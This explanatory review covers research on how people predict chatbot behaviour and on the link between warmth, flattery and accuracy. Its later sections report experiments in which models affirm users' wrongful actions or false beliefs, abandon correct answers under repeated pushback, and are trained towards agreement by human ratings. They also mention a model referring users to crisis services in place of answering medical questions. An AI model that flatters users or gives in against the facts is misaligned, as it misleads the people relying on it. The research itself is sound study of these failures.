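The researchers made GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer with a single number or letter, without reasoning first. It might have chosen differently if it had worked through each problem, and newer models may choose differently too.

Models differed widely even in 2024. The researchers gave the same problems to three others, and these are the numbers of tokens, out of 100, that each gave away:

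| Model | Tokens given away | Relative prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.94 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.39 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.86 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.12 |

People's prediction of 31.68 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini. No single prediction about "an AI chatbot" could have been right for all four models, so the accuracy scores depend heavily on which model the researchers chose. Most of the scores for the other models were also well below 0.5. Self-projection is the more robust finding because it concerns differences between people's predictions. If two people make different predictions about the same model, at least one must be wrong, whatever the model does.

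People sometimes expect a model to behave differently from a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player guessing game in which each player aims for two-thirds of the average guess. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Lower guesses make sense against opponents who reason further ahead, and guesses fall to zero if everyone expects everyone else to keep lowering theirs. Students who chose zero against the models explained that they expected strong reasoning from them and, more surprisingly, a tendency to cooperate.

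Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50. The students had overestimated them, but the mistake didn't hurt their chances, since any number below 50 would have beaten two opponents who both chose 50. People can keep a wrong theory when acting on it works, as Kempton's thermostat owners did. About a year later, GPT-4o chose 24 in its version of the game, which would have fit the students' theory much better. A folk theory that is false of one model can therefore become roughly true of a later one.

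### How a better model can leave its user worse off

He and colleagues also worked out what these mistakes would do to someone deciding whether to delegate a choice to a model. Suppose a woman has to decide how much to give a charity she knows little about. The right amount for her depends on how effective the charity is. She has three options:

- She can give her usual amount without finding out more.
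- She can research the charity, which takes effort but lets her choose exactly the right amount.
- She can delegate the decision to a model that knows how effective the charity is but always misses her ideal amount by a fixed distance, its bias.

Her loss from giving a wrong amount is the square of its distance from the right one. Suppose her average loss from giving her usual amount is 4, and the effort of research counts as a loss of 3. She also expects only half of the model's bias (r = 0.5 in the equation above), because she assumes the model is more like people than it is. Now suppose a developer improves the model so that it misses by 3 instead of 5.

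| Option | Cost she expects | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the usual amount | 4 | 4 |
| Research the charity | 3 | 3 |
| Delegate to the old model | 2.5² = 6.25 | 5² = 25 |
| Delegate to the new model | 1.5² = 2.25 | 3² = 9 |

While only the old model is available, she does the research and loses 3. When the new one arrives, she expects to lose less by delegating than by doing the research, so she delegates and loses 9. The new model is closer to what she wants, but she is worse off because its improvement led her to delegate before it was good enough. A user who expected the full bias would have kept doing the research.

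The users harmed are those who start delegating because of an improvement. If this woman had expected only a fifth of the bias, about the best accuracy in the experiment, she would already have been using the old model, and the improvement would have reduced her loss from 25 to 9. If the developer reduced the miss to 1, delegating would be the best choice for everyone in the example.

Self-projection can also leave a user worse off than someone whom the model suits less. In one example, two users each project 40% of their own taste onto a model that chooses perfectly for the average donor. Delegating brings a loss equal to the square of the model's miss, while doing the research brings a loss of 3. The first user's ideal gift is 2.5 away from the average donor's, but she expects a miss of only 1.5. She delegates, expecting to lose 2.25, and actually loses 6.25. The second user's ideal gift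 is 4 away from the average donor's. She also underestimates the miss, at 2.4, but her expected loss of 5.76 is still high enough that she does the research and loses only 3.

The experiment did not test any of this, because participants predicted choices but never delegated them. The calculation also assumes that the user decides only once, cannot learn from the result, and cannot tell the model what she wants.

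### Telling a newer model what one wants

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a 2026 model. The closest study of newer models is *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). In early 2026, 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. For each person, the researchers gave the 13 choices to one agent and the written instructions to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. Both agents then tried to choose as that person would in 13 new pairs.

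The agent given people's choices matched their decisions 74% of the time, and the agent given their instructions matched 71%. An agent given no information about the person still matched 65%, partly because some of the lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives. The instructions, in which people described their own tastes, therefore added only six percentage points.

Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is not significantly different from chance. Most participants chose the agent they believed was more accurate, so their poor choices came mainly from mistaken beliefs about the agents. Those who chose the agent with their own instructions thought it was the better one, but on average it did worse.

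This result is less damning than it sounds, because the agents differed by only three percentage points on average, and with 13 test choices per person, luck must often have decided which one performed better. But participants believed the difference was much larger than it was, so they were not just guessing between two agents that seemed equally good.

Ellis and Huang got similar results when they ran the agents on GPT-5.4, with one difference that users would have had trouble predicting. When an agent had both the choices and the written instructions, and the two favoured different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A user who makes a series of risky choices and then tells both models that she hates risk could get cautious behaviour more often from Claude than from GPT-5.4.

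People's expectations of what a model will do also differ from their views on what it should do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, found that people judged a split of money somewhat less appropriate when a model made it on someone's behalf than when a person did.

### Predicting the character of one's own chatbot

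The experiments so far asked people to predict a model's choices, but *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked people to predict its traits. Eighty Americans each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Before chatting with it, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the prompt would bring out each of eight qualities: empathy, sociability, encouragement, humour, formality, sycophancy, toxicity and hallucination. Each scale ran between two opposites, such as sycophantic and honest.

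The researchers compared these ratings with activity inside the model, Llama 3.2 3B, which is small by current standards. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in this space of numbers that corresponds to a trait. Karny and colleagues found the vector for empathy in four steps:

1. Another model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair asking for deep compassion and the other for detachment, along with 40 situations such as a friend losing a job.
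2. Llama replied to every situation under every prompt, which produced 400 replies, and the researchers recorded its activations.
3. An LLM judge rated the empathy in each reply, and the researchers discarded replies that did not match their prompt.
4. They averaged the activations for the compassionate replies, did the same for the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

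To score a participant's prompt, they took the activations at its last token, a, and measured how far these pointed along the persona vector, b:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the length of b. For example, if the lists had two numbers each instead of thousands, with b = (3, 4) and a = (2, 1), then a · b would be 6 + 4 = 10, the length of b would be √(9 + 16) = 5, and the score would be 10/5 = 2. A negative score would mean that the prompt pushed the model towards detachment. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest score they could get from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible.

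They treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits, giving 16 traits, and dropped "toxic" because no participant's prompt activated it. Participants misjudged 11 of the remaining 15. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, factual, funny and casual, and less sycophantic, formal and serious, than the scores indicated. Most people who write a prompt for a supportive companion presumably want both warmth and honesty, but the model's internal activity suggested more flattery and less honesty than they expected.

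However, the study compared participants' predictions with the model's internal activity before it generated a reply. Nobody scored the chatbots' replies to participants, so the study does not show that the chatbots behaved differently from what their creators predicted. The vectors also measured some traits better than others. In a check using prompts written to express each trait at five strengths, the intended strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but 56% for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination. Participants' apparent overconfidence about honesty and factual accuracy is therefore based on the weaker measurements.

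Converting the ratings may also have exaggerated the errors, as Karny and colleagues acknowledge. A participant who rated her chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy may have been comparing it with a kind friend, while the researchers' scale compared it with the most empathetic prompts they could generate. Her rating could then be too high on their scale even if she knew exactly how the chatbot would behave. This problem doesn't affect the ranking of prompts, which participants predicted rather well. Their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, at 0.68 for empathy, so they could tell which prompts would produce more empathy, though they may have misjudged how much.

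About half the participants saw their chatbot's scores in a chart before the conversation. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but they revised their prompts no more often than the other participants and ended up with similar chatbots. They also did not become more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but the chart may not have caused this, because trust did not rise significantly more in their group than in the other between the start and the end of the study. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not give it priority, and then received false information from it.

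### From one answer to the next

Outside experiments, people mostly form their expectations of a model by seeing it get some questions right or wrong and inferring what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

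The dataset contains 18,972 examples. In each, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to another question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, ethics and puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, they did not expect a model to be better at arithmetic because it had correctly answered a question about a television comedy. When people did generalise, a small language model trained on the examples could predict many of the changes. According to that model, people were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one.

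These habits work for people because human abilities go together in familiar ways. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve the hardest problems and gives it all three kinds. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong, while the first model makes no mistakes. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but it does worse in use because its user cannot tell where it will fail.

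Real models produced milder versions of this. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly answered an economics question that involved a calculation but failed a plain arithmetic problem. It also kept track of three footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but not in a nearly identical one. People who saw the correct answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

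Vafa and colleagues then tested whether larger models matched people's expectations better. They scored each pair of questions with this formula:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on the model's errors. α is 1 for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, and 99 for a user who relies on it only when she is at least 99% sure it is right. With an α of 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.57 out of 1. With an α of 99, it had the worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, had the best, at 0.392.

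The reversal is very small. At a weight of 99, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people were about 62% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed and about 61% confident in Alpaca on the ones it failed. The small language model estimated these beliefs, and each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 was really worse. The scores are stronger evidence that GPT-4's much greater ability did not make its failures easier to foresee.

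All eight models are now old, and newer ones fail far fewer of these questions, but the underlying problem remains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers that a model may define a metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise one, which would be strange in a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

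### Mistaking what is hard for a model

People make these errors partly because they assume that what is hard for them is also hard for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption on 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, and whether it got a problem wrong was unrelated to how hard people found it.

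Participants nevertheless expected the chatbot to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when they predicted a person's performance (−0.32 against −0.65), so they did not treat the chatbot entirely as a person. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard one. These inferences would be sensible for a human student but were mistaken for this chatbot, because failing an easy problem did not mean that it was bad at mathematics.

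The mistake can push people towards using a model for everything or nothing. In another experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded on 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

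Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how human the AI seemed. For half the participants it had a name, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a plain "black box".

| Final decision | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Use the AI only for hard problems | 55% | 73% |

A few touches of personality led more people to the wrong policy of using the AI for everything, even after 60 rounds of feedback. The loss in accuracy was modest. Over ten easy and ten hard problems, the best policy would yield about 14.4 correct answers, using the AI for everything 13.2, and using only people 10.1. For a user who would otherwise avoid AI, using it for everything would still have been an improvement. The groups were small, at 59 and 58 people.

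The same assumption can make people give up on a good chatbot too soon. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed some of these failures to about 900 current or expectant parents. Half saw errors that a person might plausibly make, and half saw stranger ones, though other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. In an invented example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. A plausible human error would be to explain where to install it, and a stranger one would be to recommend baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the stranger errors. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it.

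Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so a bizarre error was weaker evidence of its general quality than the parents supposed. A user who sees her chatbot miscount the letters in a word may similarly conclude that she cannot trust it with her tax return. Neither the miscount nor a brilliant answer about something else is good evidence of how well it would handle the return.

More feedback improves people's predictions, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who watched an AI succeed or fail revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory prescribes. They handed more decisions to the AI when they believed it was more accurate. A user may therefore overreact to one odd mistake because it would be alarming in a person, yet still be too slow to learn how often the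 chatbot is right.

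## Warmth and agreement as signs of reliability: controlled experiments

People also judge a chatbot's reliability by how it treats them. They may assume that a warm assistant is dependable, as the tax user did, or that one that takes their side has weighed the matter fairly. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 give little support to either inference. Models trained to be warmer made more errors, although researchers disagree about how much of the increase was due to the warmth. People also judged flattering advice to be just as objective as critical advice.

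### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that warmer models become more sycophantic, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They changed the manner of five existing models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) and compared each with its original:

1. They took 1,617 conversations from a public collection donated by ChatGPT users, with equal shares of several kinds of request, such as factual, creative and technical ones.
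2. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation. Its instructions were to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged.
3. They fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies, which means that they continued its training on this small set. Human raters confirmed that the results were warmer.
4. They put the same questions to the original and warm versions, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

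The questions had definite answers, and a wrong answer to some of them could do harm. The warm models made more errors on every set:

| Questions | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the relative increase was about 60%. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the rise as 10 to 30 points. That range is well above the averages for plain questions, so it presumably describes particular models and the harder conditions below. In one of their examples, most models describe the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack as a hoax, while a warm model says it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

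The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

They also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions made more errors when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. A sad user who is mistaken about her medication is therefore among the people these warm models are most likely to mislead, and also among those a warm manner is most likely to comfort.

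### How much of the damage came from warmth

Any extra training can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but the researchers still found a 6.99-point rise in errors after adjusting for length.

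For the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not by itself raise error rates much in these three models.

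Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that separating the effect of warmth from that of the extra training requires a control model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Here are some of the resulting scores, as percentages of correct answers:

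| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama | 39 | 25 | 41 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek | 82 | 55 | 59 |
| Common misconceptions, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Trivia, DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| Trivia, Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |

Training on the original replies often did at least as much harm as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

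Both teams could be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the cold controls came from the three larger or more capable models in the earlier study. Extra training of any kind may damage a small model, while a larger one may lose accuracy only when the training makes it warmer. Alternatively, the cold style may have improved the answers, hiding some damage from the training. Training a large model on unaltered replies would separate these explanations, but neither team did so.

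Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. They made a second training set that resembled the test questions more closely, and warm training on it did little harm to mathematics or trivia scores. But all three warm versions scored lower on a test of honesty, which compares a model's assertions under pressure with the beliefs it otherwise states. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. This time the experiment had no version with unaltered replies, so the cause remains uncertain.

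### Does the result apply to commercial chatbots?

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. GPT-4o was a commercial model, but they added warmth after its normal training by training it to imitate rewritten replies. A developer can instead reward warmth and accuracy together. They also acknowledge that real users may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. But they trained on ordinary conversations, and a companionship app might train on far more intimate ones. Small companies that build such apps often use this kind of fine-tuning, so the finding applies most directly to them.

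A developer can also ask for warmth in a system prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this had a smaller and less consistent effect, but when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. Shi and colleagues found that a similar prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%. They suspect the long prompt happened to help Llama reason.

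Coldness is not a reliable sign of less sycophancy in recent commercial models either. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran conversations in which a simulated user pressed a model for a favourable judgement, and scored sycophancy separately from failure to acknowledge the user's feelings. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were about equally sycophantic, in 26% and 27% of the relevant scenarios. But Grok was cold or dismissive in 26% of the scenarios that tested for this, and GPT-6 Astra in only 1%.

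Ibrahim and colleagues compared each model only with a warmer copy of itself. Differences in accuracy between products can be much larger, as with the steep fall in hallucination rate between two generations of Gemini. A warm new chatbot may easily be more accurate than a curt old one, so a user choosing between products learns very little about their accuracy from their manner.

### How often models take the user's side

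An assistant that agrees with its user may be right, so researchers studying sycophancy need cases in which agreement is probably a mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for such cases in personal advice, where users want to know whether they behaved well and there is no answer to look up.

They gave 11 models three collections of messages and calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

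endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

| Messages | Number | People's rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal actions | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

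Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users' actions 49% more often than people do. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The 87% in the table is based on the same reading and adds 48 points to the human rate of 39%.

The models sometimes expressed approval indirectly. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. A reader could mistake this academic wording for detachment.

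The rates leave out replies that took no clear position, which was most of them. For a typical model, only about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests counted. For the Reddit posts, the models couldn't give a balanced reply, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier preprint of the study, describe instructing them to output only one of two verdicts. Choosing a verdict at random would also have cleared about half of the writers. The 51% therefore shows that the models often cleared writers whose conduct human readers condemned, but the comparison with people on general advice is better evidence that the models lean towards the user.

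### What agreement does to the person who receives it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of a Reddit post and read one reply, which either approved of the writer's behaviour or agreed with the readers who had condemned it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

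The table compares people who received approval with those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

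Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Participants rated the approving replies about 9% higher in quality in two of the experiments and 15% higher in the other. They also trusted the model's capability 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They gave these answers in a survey straight after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they actually used the model again.

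The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The critical version had to find the user's conduct unacceptable, so it could not give balanced advice. Some participants in the live chats may have done nothing wrong, and they would have had good reason to trust it less. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The 9% and 13% figures therefore measure how much people prefer approval to condemnation, and their preference for approval over balanced advice could be smaller.

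### Objectivity and friendly tone

Participants often described the approving model as "objective", "fair" or free from bias. According to Stanford University, they rated it and the critical model as equally objective. If they had been able to detect flattery, they should have described the approving model in these terms less often than the critical one. This suggests that users can't tell which kind of model they are talking to from how objective its opinions seem.

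Seeing an adviser as objective may make its flattery more effective. In an experiment that attributed replies to either a person or an AI, approval did more to convince people that they were right, and to reduce their willingness to make amends, when they saw the adviser as more objective. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not make them less susceptible to its flattery.

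In the first experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content, so participants read approval or criticism in either a friendly or a machine-like style. Participants were influenced by what the reply said about their actions, but its style made no significant difference to whether they thought they were right or wanted to make amends. Co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters that making the delivery more neutral "made no difference" (Fortune, 2026).

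The one effect of style was that a friendly tone narrowed the gap in moral trust between approving and critical replies. This suggests that friendliness makes criticism a little easier to trust, although the effect was only just statistically significant.

This result fits Ibrahim and colleagues' better than it may seem to. They tried to change only the models' style, but their training also changed what the models said. Cheng and colleagues held the content fixed, and friendly wording alone had little effect on people's judgement. In an ordinary conversation, the user sees only the finished reply and cannot tell whether the warmth came with a change of content.

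### The accurate assistant and the popular one

When researchers ask people what they want from AI, truthfulness is among the most common answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people also rate an assistant more highly when it sticks to the truth. They used system prompts to create personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two sycophantic personas were told to agree with the user, one mildly and one strongly, and the baseline had no such instructions.

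The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. They asked the personas questions about common misconceptions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer.

| Persona | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% |

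The personas knew about the same amount, so the large differences under pressure came from how readily they gave in.

Next, 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. People also found the objective persona less respectful than any of the others.

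The ratings show that users can place more trust in a model that is less steady under pressure, at least when the conversation gives them no chance to check. No participant knowingly preferred a wrong answer, since the policy questions had no correct answers and participants never saw how the personas did on the test. The objective persona may also have disagreed less kindly, because the prompts did not control tone and agreement separately.

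People became less confident of their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 4% of discussions with the baseline, though they changed their opinions about equally often with every persona. On questions where thoughtful people disagree, losing some confidence may be a sensible response to a good argument, but it may also be unpleasant enough to lower the rating.

In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them using a persona's feedback. Those who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but scores from an LLM grader showed no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails. Perhaps the objective persona's greater independence had no measurable benefit because a short email leaves little to correct.

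### Warning people about flattery

A label might help people notice flattery they would otherwise miss. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict. The chatbot always took their side. A control group saw no banner above the chat, and the other participants saw one of three. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI, and it had no detectable effect. The second added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

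The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings, compared with no banner, in Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation). Values around 0.2 count as small.

| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in capability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
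| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first four effects were statistically significant and the last two were not. The researchers conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. One possible reason is that the warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for. Another is that people readily accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on themselves.

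The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, barely more than the 0.09 drop in participants' belief that they were right, although only the first reduction was significant. Before the experiment, the researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The data are compatible with the strongest warning reducing participants' belief that they were right by up to 0.20, so they do not rule out a useful effect. They do rule out a useful effect of that warning on willingness to make amends. Both kinds of effect were small, so having read that chatbots flatter people may not protect a user.

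### Ratings as a training signal

Developers use people's preferences to train models, so a preference for agreement can end up in the next model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on current models' habits, cites evidence that replies that match a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training on these ratings can make models less truthful.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare a reply that corrects a user's mistake with one that agrees with it, and they choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot is then rewarded according to its predictions. Under ideal conditions, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by

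(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/k)

where k sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If k is 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that gave the two replies equally often before training would then agree with the mistake 88% of the time. The numbers are invented, and real training seldom reaches this ideal, but they show how a bias too small for any single rater to notice can become a habit.

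If people return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, its developer gets more ratings from satisfied users and higher engagement, which can encourage the developer to make the chatbot even more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues think that this has probably already made models more sycophantic, and that market pressure will not correct it. Developers do sometimes act against this incentive. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

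Naveed and Fain's results suggest the incentive has a limit. People did not rate the two sycophantic personas significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests with two possible answers. A developer who made that model even more agreeable would have lost accuracy without gaining approval. Developers can also reward correct answers, though this is harder in personal advice, where there is often no agreed answer.

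### Separating kindness from agreement

These findings don't mean that chatbots should be cold. Someone frightened by a diagnosis may need her fear acknowledged before she can take in the facts, and someone who feels dismissed may stop asking questions. A model that handles emotion badly can also fail to answer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

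Pulipaka and colleagues show how kindness differs from agreement by describing a user who believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A sycophantic chatbot would agree that the earth is flat to make the user feel better, and a cold one would lecture about physics and ignore the humiliation. A good one would say plainly that the earth is round and also respond to the hurt.

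The researchers tested whether instructions could produce such replies. With a prompt that put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but the model was cold or dismissive in 42% of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5%. With a balanced prompt, which asked the model to hold its position under pressure and also to recognise what the user had disclosed, the sycophancy rate was 25% and the coldness rate about 1%. All four models tested with the balanced prompt became much less sycophantic without becoming colder. However, the researchers had tuned this prompt on the same rules the judge used for scoring, so it may work less well elsewhere.

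Training can also separate warmth from agreement, at least partly. Shi and colleagues trained models to be warm in emotional support, direct in mathematics and firm when a user pressed a false view. Llama then resisted sycophancy in 9.6% of test cases, up from 3.7%, but was still sycophantic in over 90%.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a form of training that made every model tested warmer than its original and also safer in handling harmful requests. The paper offers a geometric explanation, using directions in a model's activations like the persona vectors described earlier. If v is the direction for warmth and w the direction for complying with harmful requests, each with a length of 1, their overlap is

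cos θ = v · w

where θ is the angle between them. An overlap near 1 means that pushing a model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance, while an overlap near 0 means that one can change without the other. Training reduced the overlap substantially in Llama-3.1-8B, where it had been high, and only slightly in Mistral and Qwen, where it was already low. If the explanation is right, how much a model's warmth says about its willingness to give in depends on the model, and a user has no way to see the angle.

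## User complaints checked against tests: flattery, coldness, decline and political slant

Public complaints come from people using chatbots for their own purposes, sometimes for months, whereas researchers choose the models and conversations in an experiment. In 2025 and 2026, many users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, that the model replacing GPT-4o was cold, that companies had secretly made their models worse, or that chatbots leaned to the political left. In each case, users had usually noticed something real, sometimes before the developer did, but they were less reliable about what had changed and why.

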